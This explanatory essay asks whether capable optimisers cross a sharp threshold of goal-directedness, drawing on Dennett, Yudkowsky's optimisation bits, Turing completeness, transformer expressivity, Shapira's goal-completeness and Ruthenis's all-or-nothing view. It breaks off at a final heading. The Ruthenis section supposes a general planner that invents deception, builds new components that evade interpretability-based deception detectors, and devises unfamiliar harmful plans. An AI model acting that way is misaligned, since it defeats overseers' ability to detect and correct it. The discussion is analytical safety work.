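# Is There a Threshold of Goal-Directedness in Capable Optimisers?

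## What a threshold of goal-directedness would be

Goal-directedness is the extent to which we can explain a system's behaviour by saying that it chooses actions for their outcomes. People have plenty of it, stones have none, and machines fall somewhere in between. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about whether there is a threshold in that range. Some think that a system good enough at finding ways to reach goals of any sort becomes a different kind of thing from a tool, much as a Turing-complete machine (one that can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory) differs from a machine that falls just short. Others think that goal-directedness increases by degrees, with no sharp threshold.

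If there is a threshold of goal-directedness, safety methods that worked below it may fail above it. Otherwise, years of experience with modest systems are a fair guide to powerful ones.

### A thermostat, a chess program and a person

A thermostat reads the temperature and switches a boiler on or off. It has two responses and no model of the future. A typical chess program works through possible moves, predicts the replies, scores the resulting positions and plays the move with the best score. It does all this on sixty-four squares and for one aim. A woman of thirty planning a career also compares futures, but she has no fixed list of options. She can, for example, retrain, move abroad or start a business with her sister. The facts she needs come from economics, law and her own temperament, and she may change her aim halfway through.

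Several things change along this series, but not all at the same step. The chess program is the first to predict and rank consequences. The person is the first to have breadth and to be able to take up a new goal. Anyone who expects a threshold has to say which of these changes creates it.

An *optimiser* is a system that makes outcomes that rank high on some ordering much more likely than they would be by chance. Even a thermostat is an optimiser, because it makes a room more likely to be near 20 degrees. A *bounded tool* does one kind of task by fixed means within a fixed domain, as a thermostat or a chess program does. A *general optimiser* accepts goals in many domains, including new ones, and finds effective ways to reach them. People are the familiar example, and how close AI systems have come to this is part of the dispute.

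Generality and goal-directedness are separate properties. A chess program is about as goal-directed as a machine can be, but it can only play chess. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) granted that the best way to predict the chess computers of his day was to assume they would make the rational move, but he called their rationality "pinched and artificial" because no man or animal is just a machine for playing chess.

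### Optimisation power in bits

One way to look for a threshold is to build a scale and see whether it has a break in it. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, proposed the scale that much of this debate takes for granted. List the possible outcomes and rank them by the system's preferences. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the system reached, and divide by the total. The result is the chance that a random pick would have done as well. Turn the fraction upside down, take the logarithm to base 2, and the answer is the system's optimisation power in bits:

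optimisation power = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one reached)

Suppose a school has 1,024,000 possible timetables, and a program finds one of the best 1,000. The program has hit a target of 1 in 1,024, or 1 in 2¹⁰, so it has exerted 10 bits of optimisation. Twenty bits correspond to a target of about one in a million. A thermostat exerts 5 bits if it holds a room within a one-degree band when the temperature would otherwise wander evenly over 32 degrees.

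This scale has no point where tools stop and agents begin. Each extra bit halves the target, so the step from 5 bits to 6 is the same size as the step from 500 to 501. The scale also treats every system as an *outcome pump*, meaning anything that reliably brings about a narrow set of outcomes, however it does so.

Because the score doesn't depend on method, it gives odd results, as readers pointed out in comments on Yudkowsky's follow-up post, *Measuring Optimization Power*. One imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not land heads on its next toss. A random toss would achieve this about half the time, so the AI can score only about one bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then builds a vast power station around a star to keep checking that the coin is gone. Another described a village idiot who outscores Einstein by learning the password to an enormous abandoned bank account.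 Bits measure how narrow a target a system hits, but not how much of the world it rearranges on the way or whether it could later hit a different target.

Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", so it depends not only on bits of optimisation but also on the resources a system uses and the range of domains in which it can optimise. In a reply under the earlier post, he gave cross-domain optimisation as part of what separates human intelligence and natural selection from the narrow AI programs of 2008 and from non-primate animals. Someone who believes in the threshold can therefore accept that the scale of bits is perfectly smooth and place the break in breadth or in the machinery instead.

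### Two accounts of what a goal is

Whether there could be a break in a system's internal workings depends on what it means for the system to have a goal. Dennett's account starts from prediction. One can predict what an alarm clock will do from the physics of its parts (the *physical stance*) or, more easily, by assuming it will do what its maker designed it to do (the *design stance*). When both methods are impractical, as they are for some systems, one can adopt the *intentional stance*. This means treating the system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. A player facing a strong chess computer does this without thinking. She cannot trace the program, so she works out the computer's best move and prepares for it.

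Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, claimed that having beliefs and desires is just being a system whose behaviour can be reliably predicted by attributing beliefs and desires to it. One worry is that this would include everything. Even a lectern, in his example, could be described as staying still because it longs to remain at the centre of the civilised world. Dennett excludes the lectern because this description predicts nothing that we couldn't already predict. Yudkowsky used much the same test, on which stating a system's goal is worthwhile when it shortens the description of what the system will do. It does so for IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose win is much easier to foresee than its moves, but not for a coin that always comes up heads, where saying "it wants heads" adds nothing.

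This view still treats goals as more than a matter of taste. Dennett imagined Martians who predict human affairs particle by particle and never think of anyone as wanting anything. They foresee the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares, but they miss the fact that countless other movements, by other fingers, would have had the same effect on the market. That fact holds whether or not anyone notices it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) take a harder line in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They argue that a measurement of goal-directedness reveals only how well a modelling framework fits a system, and no objective property of the system.

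On the rival account, whether a system has a goal depends on what is inside it, much as whether a person has a virus does, even if outsiders may have to guess from symptoms. For an AI model, the deciding fact might be that it stores a representation of the goal, or that it has a component that generates plans and ranks them by their predicted results. The two accounts can classify the same machine differently. LessWrong's *Goal-Directedness*, an entry on an online forum where much of this debate takes place, describes simple learning agents that map each situation straight to an action. Such an agent can drive its surroundings towards a particular state although nothing in it represents that state. It has a goal according to the intentional stance, which predicts its behaviour well, but not according to the rival account, because a search of its internals would find no goal.

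This choice largely settles what sort of threshold is possible. Predictive success comes in degrees, so on Dennett's account goal-directedness should too. His example was a thermostat. A simple one hardly has beliefs about *heat*, since the same mechanism, attached to other parts, would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. But suppose it could also detect shivering occupants, use some geography (if this is Winnipeg in December, it is probably cold), and buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, there are fewer other jobs the device could do unaltered, and its inner states become more definitely *about* this room. Enough additions would eventually lead to a person, and Dennett found "no magic moment" along the way. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a later summary for AI safety researchers, therefore proposes asking how far it makes sense to treat a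 given system as an agent, instead of debating whether future systems will be agents. Researchers have since built formal measures in this spirit, including the one in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024).

If goals are internal structures, a sharp line is conceivable, because a machine might contain the relevant structure or lack it. But the structure could also develop as gradually as anything in Dennett's account, with a component that ranks plans looking one step ahead, then two, then ten. Rajcic and Søgaard add that different systems can have quite different machinery behind the same goal, and that some of what makes a goal the goal it is may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse can be hunting cheese while tracking only something yellow. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and fed the raw weights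 to a second classifier, which did no better than chance at telling which task a network had learned. This is weak evidence, because a network that separates two clouds of points doesn't steer anything, and a method that fails on raw weights might succeed on a network's activity as it runs. The conceptual objections are stronger, but they count mainly against finding *particular* goals inside a system. The general process of ranking predicted outcomes might still be present in some machines and absent from others.

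Dennett gives a reason to expect something like a threshold. He observed that when designers want slightly richer behaviour, adding ten per cent more inputs can multiply a system's internal complexity by orders of magnitude. Brains are finite and cope anyway, so he inferred that they must represent things in some compact, endlessly extensible way, perhaps rather like a language. He did not present this as a threshold, but if he was right, some new kind of machinery must appear between the thermostat and the person, even if the predictive power of the intentional stance increases smoothly from one to the other.

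### Four meanings of "threshold"

People who argue about "the threshold" often mean different things by it. A *definitional* threshold is a property that a system either has or lacks, with nothing in between. A couple is either married or not, for example, and two people who have lived together for twenty years may marry without changing how they live. Turing completeness is the standard example among machines. Crossing a definitional threshold can be harmless. A program that tries every possible plan in turn might count in theory as able to reach any goal, yet need longer than the age of the universe to reach one.

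A *mechanistic* threshold is the point at which a new kind of internal process appears, whether or not behaviour changes at once. For example, a child who recognises fifty words by sight may start to sound out the letters. She could already read those fifty words perfectly, so testing her on them would miss the change, but giving her an unfamiliar word would reveal it. Similarly, a chess program that looks up stored replies and one that searches for good moves may play identically in every stored position. Testing AI systems only on familiar cases could miss the same kind of change.

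A *capability jump* is a sudden rise in measured performance after a small change in the system or its training. If someone learns a four-digit door code one digit at a time, her chance of opening the door on the first try rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100, 1 in 10 and finally certainty. On a chart, her first-try success rate stays almost flat near zero and then jumps from 10 per cent to 100. Measured in bits, her progress is even, at about 3.3 bits per digit, and she learned the fourth digit by the same process as the third. A jump on a chart may therefore come from the choice of what to measure or from a mechanistic change, and we can't tell which from the chart alone.

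Last, there are *practical* thresholds, points on a gradual scale that matter because the consequences change there. A river rises a centimetre an hour behind a four-metre embankment. At 3.99 metres the town is dry, and at 4.01 the cellars are filling. The water is no different and rises no faster, and no definition of "river" depends on its height. The threshold depends on the embankment as much as on the river, so the town can raise it by building higher. An AI system's skill at planning might likewise improve steadily until it exceeds its operators' ability to notice a bad plan, and that point would depend partly on the operators.

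Evidence about one kind of threshold is often weak evidence about the others. A smooth climb in test scores is evidence against a capability jump, but a new mechanism may still have appeared, or the system may have crossed a practical threshold. Proving that a sharp definition exists doesn't show that any real machine changes its behaviour on crossing it. Dennett's gradualism leaves room for practical thresholds, and it gives less support than one might expect for generalising from weaker systems to stronger ones. He thought the differences between a thermostat and a person were differences of degree, but so large that understanding how the simple system works inside tells us very little about the complex one.

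## Turing completeness and the idea of a goal-complete machine

Turing completeness is an undisputed sharp threshold in computing. People who expect a threshold for optimisers often have this example in mind, so it helps to understand what makes it sharp before asking whether goal-directedness could have a similar one.

### How a machine becomes universal

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that works on a paper tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol. The machine has a fixed number of states and a table of rules. At each step it reads the symbol in front of it and follows the rule for that symbol and its current state: it writes a symbol, moves one square left or right, and enters a new state or stops. For example, a machine with two rules can add one to a number written as a row of strokes, but it can do nothing else. It moves right when it reads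 a stroke, and it writes a stroke and stops when it reads a blank, so four strokes become five.

Turing noticed that a machine's table of rules can be written as a string of symbols on a tape. He designed a *universal* machine, which starts with another machine's table and input on its tape. It *simulates* the other machine step by step, looking up each move in the table and updating a record of that machine's tape, position and state. When the other machine would stop, the universal machine stops too, with the same answer. The universal machine's own rules never change, so to make it multiply instead of add, one changes only the tape. Universal machines can be very small. One that Turlough Neary and Damien Woods published in 2009 has 15 states and 2 symbols, so it needs at most 30 rules.

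A system is Turing-complete if it can simulate every Turing machine. Turing completeness doesn't come in degrees. Any two universal machines can simulate each other, so neither can compute anything that the other can't. Adding a second tape or a larger alphabet might save time, but it wouldn't let a universal machine solve any more problems.

A small change in a system's rules can stop it from being universal. A *Lag system*, described by the logician Hao Wang in 1963, keeps a row of symbols. At each step it reads the first few, finds the matching rule, adds that rule's output to the end of the row and deletes the first symbol. If every rule adds one symbol, the row stays the same length, so the system has a fixed memory and must eventually stop or repeat itself. The row can grow if some rules add two. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and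 Zanini, 2024) proves that a growing Lag system can simulate any Turing machine even if it reads only two symbols at a time. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) uses a universal Lag system in which 1,843 rules add one symbol and 14 add two. If those 14 rules also added only one, the system would no longer be universal.

### What universality leaves out

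This threshold is exact only for an idealised machine, such as Turing's, whose tape never runs out. Every real computer has finite memory, so strictly speaking it falls below the threshold, like the Lag system whose row can't grow. Programmers still call a laptop Turing-complete because all it lacks is unlimited memory.

Universality also guarantees nothing about speed, because a simulation gives the same answer but can take much longer. A woman with a pencil and enough paper could work through a chess program's instructions by hand and arrive at the same move as the computer. If the program carries out a billion instructions per move and she manages one a second, each move takes her about 32 years.

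A simple system can also be universal. Rule 110 is a row of black and white cells that all change at the same time. A white cell turns black if the cell to its right is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black. Otherwise nothing changes. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is Turing-complete, given a suitable starting row, which must include an endlessly repeating pattern. The essayist Gwern Branwen has collected many systems that are Turing-complete by accident, such as CSS, the language that sets the fonts and colours of web pages. Branwen thinks it is harder to design a useful system that is *not* Turing-complete than one that is.

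Crossing the threshold of Turing completeness changes very little by itself. Rule 110 could run any program, including an advanced AI, if given the right starting row, but with most starting rows it just makes patterns.

### Transformers with and without written steps

Language models have also crossed the threshold, in the same idealised sense. They are *transformers*, networks that pass a text through a fixed stack of layers and produce one more token (a word or part of a word). Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, compared transformers that must answer at once with transformers that can first write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, and read them back.

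A transformer that has to answer immediately, without writing anything down first, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of simple logic gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and without the number of gates growing too fast. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and then swaps pairs of cups thousands of times. Tracking the ball takes almost no memory, but it requires following one swap after another. If a widely held conjecture is right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this reliably for shuffles of every length when it has to answer immediately. Writing down the ball's new position after each swap makes the problem easy.

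Merrill and Sabharwal found that what a transformer can do depends on how many steps it writes. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys this result and later ones, including the case with no limit on the number of steps.

| Written steps for an input of length *n* | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most the problems that need only a logarithmic amount of memory |
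| About *n* | Every problem that a machine with a fixed memory can solve, and some others |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Everything that a Turing machine can solve |

The transformer has no tape, so it uses its own output as a substitute. For each step of the Turing machine, it writes one token that records the machine's new state, the symbol written and the direction moved. To find the symbol the machine reads next, the transformer adds up all the moves to get the current position, finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up the symbol it wrote.

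Mathematicians haven't proved that each row of this table covers more problems than the row above it. TC⁰ might contain every problem that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time. But the first and last rows do differ, because every problem in TC⁰ needs only logarithmic memory and some computable problems provably need more. Some of the proofs also assume a simplified version of *attention*, the mechanism by which a transformer picks out relevant earlier tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 proof that transformers with a commonly used kind of attention are also Turing-complete if they can write without limit.

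These results concern what some transformer could do, but Schuurmans and colleagues tested an actual one, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They switched off the randomness in its choice of words and found a single prompt under which it correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a universal Lag system. A Lag system only applies its rules repeatedly, so the prompted model could run any program, given an unlimited string of text and a window that moves along it. Lewandowski and colleagues did the same with Meta's Llama 4 and their own set of 1,857 rules. They then tested untrained networks with random weights. For each network, they trained only separate components to translate the Lag system's symbols into and out of a form that suited it. Above a minimum size, which depended on the design, these networks also applied every rule correctly.

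They conclude that training adds *programmability*, meaning how easy it is to find an input that makes the model compute what one wants. They add that critics are wrong to blame a language model's failures at planning or arithmetic on a limit to what such models can compute. This is right, but a prompt is useless if nobody can find it. Merrill and Sabharwal give a similar warning about their own proofs, which show that a suitable transformer exists but not that training would produce it.

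If a network that has learned nothing can be universal, we can infer almost nothing about how a model will behave from its universality. The number of steps a model can write is more informative, but Merrill and Sabharwal treat it as a resource that, like time or memory, can vary by degree.

### Shapira's argument

In *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI*, the software entrepreneur Liron Shapira (2023) proposed a counterpart to universality for the pursuit of goals. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as broadly capable as people. Shapira calls an AI *goal-complete* if it takes an arbitrary goal as input and effectively steers the future toward it. A program that only plays Go doesn't qualify, because its makers built in the goal of winning at Go. A goal-complete AI would accept that goal, but also "cut this city's water leaks by a third" or "get my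 cousin elected to the council".

He then compares this to the universal machine. Just as a universal machine can run any other machine's computation, a goal-complete AI can optimise for any other AI's goal. The goal corresponds to the program on the tape, and the machinery that pursues it stays the same whatever the goal is.

The rest of the argument is a prediction based on the history of electronics. In the 1970s, engineers built some arcade games as special-purpose circuits. The board inside Breakout (1976) could play only Breakout. General-purpose processors running software then replaced such circuits, first in games and later almost everywhere. A microwave oven today contains a chip that can run any program, loaded with one that controls the oven. Shapira observes that an electric toothbrush now has much the same architecture as the computer that guided Apollo to the Moon. He thinks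 someone who understood Turing completeness could have predicted this shift half a century ago, because games, word processors and spreadsheets all process information and so can all run on a general-purpose computer.

Shapira expects AI to go the same way. He argues that today's tools are clumsy means of steering the future toward outcomes people want, so a general engine into which a user inserts a goal will replace them. He didn't claim that this had already happened, but he regarded GPT-4 as the furthest step yet at the time. He compared people who dismissed the risk because of GPT-4's limitations to someone who looked at a Breakout board and concluded that electronics would never do more than bounce a ball. He also pointed out that natural selection had already produced one goal-complete design, the human brain.

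Universality is all-or-nothing because one universal machine can run another's program and get the same output, even if it takes longer. The mapping leaves this out, since a goal-complete AI that takes on another's goal may get a much worse result. A person can fully adopt a chess computer's goal and still lose to it. She could play as well as the computer if she worked through its program by hand, but at 32 years a move she would lose on time. Two systems could therefore both be goal-complete and still differ enormously in what they can bring about.

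The history is also weaker support for a threshold than it looks. Shapira himself notes that processors replaced special circuits even in devices that have no use for universality. A toothbrush needs a timer. Manufacturers put a processor in it because one mass-produced part can do thousands of different jobs, and commercial pressure of this kind might well favour general AI too. But that pressure would build up gradually as general systems got cheaper and better, with no need for a sharp line between general and special ones. (Thane Ruthenis also invokes Turing completeness, but for the stronger claim that general intelligence itself is all or nothing.)

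### Can any machine pursue every goal?

A commenter on Shapira's post objected that goal-completeness makes no sense as a rigorous concept because of the *no-free-lunch theorems*. These theorems concern searches for a good option without advance information about which options are good. They show that no search method does better than blind search when we average over every possible way of scoring the options. A goal is a way of scoring outcomes, so the commenter argued that a superintelligence tested on all possible goals would do no better than a program that acts at random.

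Suppose there are four plans, A, B, C and D, and each leads to a different result. A yes/no goal marks each result as acceptable or not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible goals. Someone who always picks plan A succeeds on the 8 goals that accept A's result. Always picking B also gives 8, and picking at random gives 8 on average. Even if she can try several plans and check after each one whether she has succeeded, the order makes no difference, because she learns nothing about the other plans when one fails. Any two plans include an acceptable one for 12 goals, any three for 14, and all four for 15.

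If she reads the goal before choosing and knows what each plan leads to, she succeeds on 15 of the 16 goals at the first attempt. The exception is the goal that accepts none of the four results.

Shapira's definition makes the goal an input, so a goal-complete AI is like the chooser who reads the goal, whereas the theorem concerns choosers who don't. Another commenter illustrated the difference by noting that a person can love elephants at one time and hate them at another without any major change in how she recognises them. Similarly, knowing what the four plans lead to is useful for all 16 goals, including exact opposites. Gaining that knowledge is a separate problem, and it is possible because the real world has regularities that make experience with some plans evidence about others.

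But the objection isn't fully answered, because almost no goals have a short description. If there are 1,000 possible outcomes instead of four, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ yes/no goals. Descriptions of up to 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, can pick out fewer than 2¹⁰¹ of them, which is less than one goal in 2⁸⁹⁹. A typical goal can't be stated much more briefly than by listing a yes or no for every outcome. The real world has far more than 1,000 possible outcomes, so nobody could type in a typical goal and no machine could store it. The commenter also had in mind another kind of goal, such as putting every atom in the universe in a specified place. No available plan achieves such a goal, so a human, a monkey and a random program would all fail even if they could read it.

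Shapira replied that this was pedantic and that nobody is so strict about Turing completeness. Most Turing machines would fill their tapes with about 10¹⁰⁰ nearly random digits, he said, which no computer on Earth can do. This is a fair point about real computers, but a universal machine with unlimited time and memory could run all those programs perfectly, so Turing completeness is still an exact ideal. To meet the equivalent ideal, an optimiser with unlimited time and memory would also need to know what its actions lead to and have the means to carry them out. A brilliant strategist in a locked cell, for example, may not be able to achieve much. Shapira accepted that some goals require control over more resources than others, so how many goals a system can reach depends partly on its situation.

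"Arbitrary goal" therefore has to mean something like "any goal that someone can state and the system has the means to achieve". This set is still very large and probably contains every goal anyone would want to give an AI, but it has no exact boundary.

The same disagreement became public in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that human generality is an illusion. In Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025), he explains that people are general only over the problems they can imagine, and there are many they can't. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing *general* intelligence with *universal* intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent,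 but held that a general system's architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He called brains and today's large AI models "approximate Turing Machines".

LeCun is right that the goals people can imagine are a small fraction of all possible goals, though a machine that could achieve any of them would still be extraordinary. Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines isn't enough to support his argument, because Lewandowski and colleagues found universality in networks that had learned nothing, so universality can't explain what is special about a brain or a trained model. Hassabis also spoke of what a system can *learn*, which is more relevant, but systems learn at different speeds. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) treats human intelligence as a collection of specialised capabilities and proposes judging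 an AI by how quickly and efficiently it acquires new skills, a measure that varies by degree and gives no reason to expect a threshold.

### How much work "effectively" does

Even if we consider only goals that people can state, the definition still depends on the word "effectively". A commenter called Razied asked about an AI that acts at random until the world happens to match its goal. This AI would eventually reach any goal, so it would be goal-complete if the definition left out "effectively".

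This is true where no mistake is final, but an AI that burns down the house at random can't go on to deliver the furniture intact. On a keypad that allows any number of attempts, trying one random code a second opens a two-digit lock in 100 seconds on average, a five-digit lock in a little over a day, and a ten-digit lock in about 317 years. The method is the same in each case, but every extra digit multiplies the average wait by ten. The threshold for calling it effective is a practical one that depends on how long the person outside the door can wait.

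Shapira agreed that an AI that steers very slowly or very weakly becomes a degenerate case "at some point", but he thought one could make the same complaint about Turing completeness. A simple machine that prints every possible output, one after another, eventually prints the correct output of any program, which raises the question of whether it is universal. Another commenter replied that it isn't, because a universal machine has to halt, and added that optimisation, unlike computation, has no single correct output. Shapira answered that analogies always differ in some details.

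The machine that prints everything is not universal, because it never picks out the right answer, and we can say so without deciding how slow is too slow. We can't rule out the random actor in the same way, because success at a goal, unlike the correctness of a simulation's output, varies in degree and timing. A plan to reduce a city's water leaks might cut them by 2, 10 or 30 per cent, this year or in ten years.

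Shapira's account of humans shows the same thing. When a commenter asked what it would look like for humans *not* to be goal-complete, Shapira replied that they are goal-complete in the sense that many people in the smartest quarter of the population can produce plans that they expect to do much better than chance on a very broad range of goals. Almost every part of this is a matter of degree, including how many people, how much better than chance and how broad a range, whereas describing a machine as universal requires no such qualifications.

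His best reply was that the term is useful even without an exact boundary, because real systems fall into two groups. Humans, natural selection and probably AI within a few years are in a large cluster with a reasonable amount of general optimisation power, while other animals and narrow AI are in another. Many useful distinctions lack an exact boundary. Forests are different from gardens, for example, even though nobody can say exactly how many trees make a forest.

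This changes the claim from one about a definitional threshold to one about which systems happen to exist, and new designs can fill a gap between two clusters, as smartphones did between telephones and computers. GPT-4 was already somewhere in between by Shapira's own account, which gave it the property over an unprecedentedly large domain, though not to the degree that humans have it. Natural selection is also an odd member of the first cluster. It has produced astonishing designs, but nobody can give it an arbitrary goal, although animal breeders can push it in directions they like. If it belongs there, the cluster must be based on optimisation power, which is measured in bits, on a scale with no break.

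### Why engineers still use simple controllers

Another commenter, a computer engineer with experience ranging from microcontrollers to AI accelerators, questioned the prediction rather than the definition. The engineer argued that general-purpose processors took over because their logic gates are cheap and extremely reliable. A processor running a microwave oven can carry out thousands of unnecessary steps and the oven will still work. If gates had failed more often, designers would have kept to short, simple circuits. The engineer considered AI in 2023 unreliable, and argued that engineers would not give a goal-directed AI control of anything important until it was measurably better.

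The engineer gave the example of a tankless water heater in which a microcontroller runs the heating element. The designer worried that the microcontroller might fail with the heat on, so they added a thermal fuse. Similarly, in a self-driving car the engineer had worked on, a microcontroller could take control from the AI model under certain conditions. The engineer expected designers to treat powerful AI the same way. They would cut a general model down to a narrow one for each job by training a smaller model to copy it, restricting its inputs and fixing its weights.

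Shapira replied that processors and special circuits get their reliability from the same components, so replacing special circuits with processors reduced reliability very little and often improved it. Software is easier to get right than a complicated circuit, and it can check and correct itself. He suggested that if every Google employee took a week off and natural disasters shut down several data centres, Google's search engine would probably keep running. He thought the heater would have needed its fuse even with a simpler circuit. He expected goal-complete AI to be at least as reliable as narrow AI at the narrow AI's own job, and he said that people would let it drive buses if it crashed less often than human drivers. He conceded that narrower systems would survive where they saved money, as special chips do in Bitcoin mining. He also conceded that the analogy would fail if some component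 specific to goal-complete AI proved unreliable, though he saw no reason to expect that.

The microcontroller supports Shapira's argument better than the engineer seems to have realised, because it is a general processor that runs one fixed program. Only the fuse is a special-purpose device. But Shapira's point about components doesn't carry over to AI. An electronics company can buy reliable logic gates and use them in either design, whereas an AI's reliability depends largely on its training. Training a system to pursue any goal it is given may not make it as reliable at driving a bus as training it only to drive. The engineer also expected a general AI's failures to be harder to diagnose. Self-driving systems often assess the road frame by frame and carry forward only a few structured facts, such as the estimated speed of the car in front. If a bus driven by a general AI crashed, investigators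 would have to search through everything the AI was processing at the time.

Shapira's prediction could still come true, because general systems may become reliable enough for one job after another. They might sort parcels for years before anyone lets them drive a bus, and even then the bus could have emergency brakes that the AI can't override.

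## The claim that general intelligence is all or nothing

Shapira predicted which machines people would find worth building. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), made a bolder claim about what happens inside them. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, published in May 2023, he argued that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. In his view, systems that have it think differently from those that lack it and will eventually be able to do far more, while those that lack it are no use for original intellectual work.

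Ruthenis shared Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's pessimism about most safety research, and he attributed his to this one belief. He defended both a definitional threshold and a mechanistic one, and he expected a jump in capability to follow.

### From two analogies to a universal planner

He began with two analogies. Turing completeness shows that an important ability can be wholly present or wholly absent. Probability theory shows that there may be only one correct way to do something. If we require degrees of belief to satisfy a few simple conditions, such as not contradicting each other, the ordinary rules of probability follow, and anyone who departs from them can be led to accept bets that guarantee a loss. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and a 60 per cent chance that it stays dry. Given those beliefs, she should be willing to pay £6 for a ticket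 that pays £10 if it rains, and £6 for one that pays £10 if it doesn't. She would spend £12 and get back £10 whatever the weather.

Ruthenis used these cases only to make his idea seem less strange, and they do. But the second also shows that we can approach a sharp standard gradually. If the woman's two figures add up to 101 per cent instead of 120, she loses 10p instead of £2.

He then argued that people have a universal ability of their own. He said they can imagine any mathematical object and can treat a complicated system as a simpler one with different rules, as when they think of a crowd of traders as a market or a long run of chess moves as a strategy. On his argument, if mathematics can describe everything in the universe, people can in principle understand everything in it. Some systems are too big to hold in one head, but pen and paper help, and Ruthenis considered such limits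 only quantitative. He thought any capable agent would need the same ability, because the world is larger than any mind in it and no agent knows in advance what it will encounter.

His evidence was that nobody has yet found anything that people can't model. If minds were only collections of special tricks, he would expect octopuses, for example, to do useful things for reasons that people could never work out. One might reply that this evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a problem that people can never solve looks just like one they haven't solved yet. The commenter cfoster0 also pointed out that the standard is generous. We say that people can understand sixteen-dimensional space, although nobody can picture it and computer programs handle it more reliably. By that standard, language models with some added software may understand a great deal too.

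An agent that can model a situation still has to work out what to do about it. Ruthenis asked his readers to imagine forgetting everything about noughts and crosses, rereading the rules, and having an hour to think before playing a machine that moves at random. He expected them to win easily and to see from the rules that the centre square is valuable, before playing a game even in their heads. An animal that finds a new fruit, by contrast, has to taste it to find out whether it is good.

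A general mind therefore needs a planner that can use any new concept as soon as the mind has formed it. Ruthenis equated general intelligence with this planner. He thought it was all or nothing because it depends on an ability to model anything, which is itself all or nothing.

The planner also links generality to goals. Ruthenis compared general reasoning to a function in a computer program that can't run without an input, which in this case is an objective. The objective can be anything and can change from moment to moment, so a general mind needn't have one fixed aim, but every step of its reasoning is directed towards some outcome. He concluded that nobody can build a general intelligence without goal-directedness, or one that is brilliant only at mathematics. Inventing a new field of mathematics means mastering unfamiliar kinds of object, and he thought a system able to do this would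 also have the machinery to invent deception.

This argument moves too quickly from a narrow sense of "objective" to a broader one. A planner asked to prove a theorem has an objective only until it finds the proof. A mathematician who wants to become head of her department has an objective that lasts for years and affects which theorems she works on. Ruthenis's function needs only the first kind of objective. To conclude that a general system would have ambitions, he relied on the further claim that training would leave it with lasting desires only loosely related to what its trainers had rewarded. That claim may be true, but it doesn't follow from the way general reasoning works.

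### Why a weak general system would be hard to spot

Ruthenis distinguished when the planner forms from when performance rises. At first the planner might have little computing power, and the rest of the system might rarely use it and often override it. He noted that humans spent thousands of years hunting and gathering after their brains had reached their modern size.

He thought this delay would mislead safety researchers. They would be like an inspector checking a sample of loans from a bank that approves almost all of them by rulebook, but lets one new employee use her judgement on one application in a thousand. The inspector would learn about the rulebook, but the report would be of little use if the bank later put the employee in charge of all its lending.

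Similarly, researchers might build a tool that detects the part of a model responsible for deceiving people. The tool would work while the model had a fixed set of parts, but Ruthenis expected it to fail once the planner could build a new part that did the same job. He expected a similar problem if developers had trained the model to reject plans that harm people in familiar ways, because the planner could come up with plans that harm them in unfamiliar ways.

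The delay could also be very short. Companies already train enormous models, so if someone found a way to make one form a general planner, that planner might have far more computing power from the start than it needed. Ruthenis thought that the change in mechanism and the jump in performance might then come within a few steps of a single training run.

Another commenter was more hopeful. People have general intelligence and most of them couldn't take over the world, so the first general AI might also be no more capable than a person. Researchers could then study it and correct their mistakes. Ruthenis replied that researchers wouldn't recognise it, and would keep training it until it was far too capable to study safely. The commenter suggested adding resources very slowly and testing for generality along the way. For example, developers could remove a scientific field from a model's training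 data and see whether the model could reinvent it.

Ruthenis doubted that such tests would work. Suppose developers train a model on everything people knew up to some date, then ask it for discoveries made later. If the gap is short, the model may succeed by combining ideas that were already known. A biologist might never have heard of the physics she needs, but a model that has read both subjects can connect them without inventing anything. If the gap runs from 1940 to 2020, nearly all humans would fail the test too, and he thought any AI that passed would already be dangerous. He accepted that a suitable gap might exist in between, but he didn't know how to find it.

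If he is right, his theory is hard to test during the period when testing is safe. This is a problem for him too, because if a weak general system behaves much like a system with no planner, we can't use its behaviour as evidence that the planner is a separate thing. When the commenter asked whether he knew that humans have general intelligence mainly by observing his own thinking and assuming that others are similar, he said "more or less", and added his theoretical argument and the lack of anything people can't model.

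### Universal planners that achieve little

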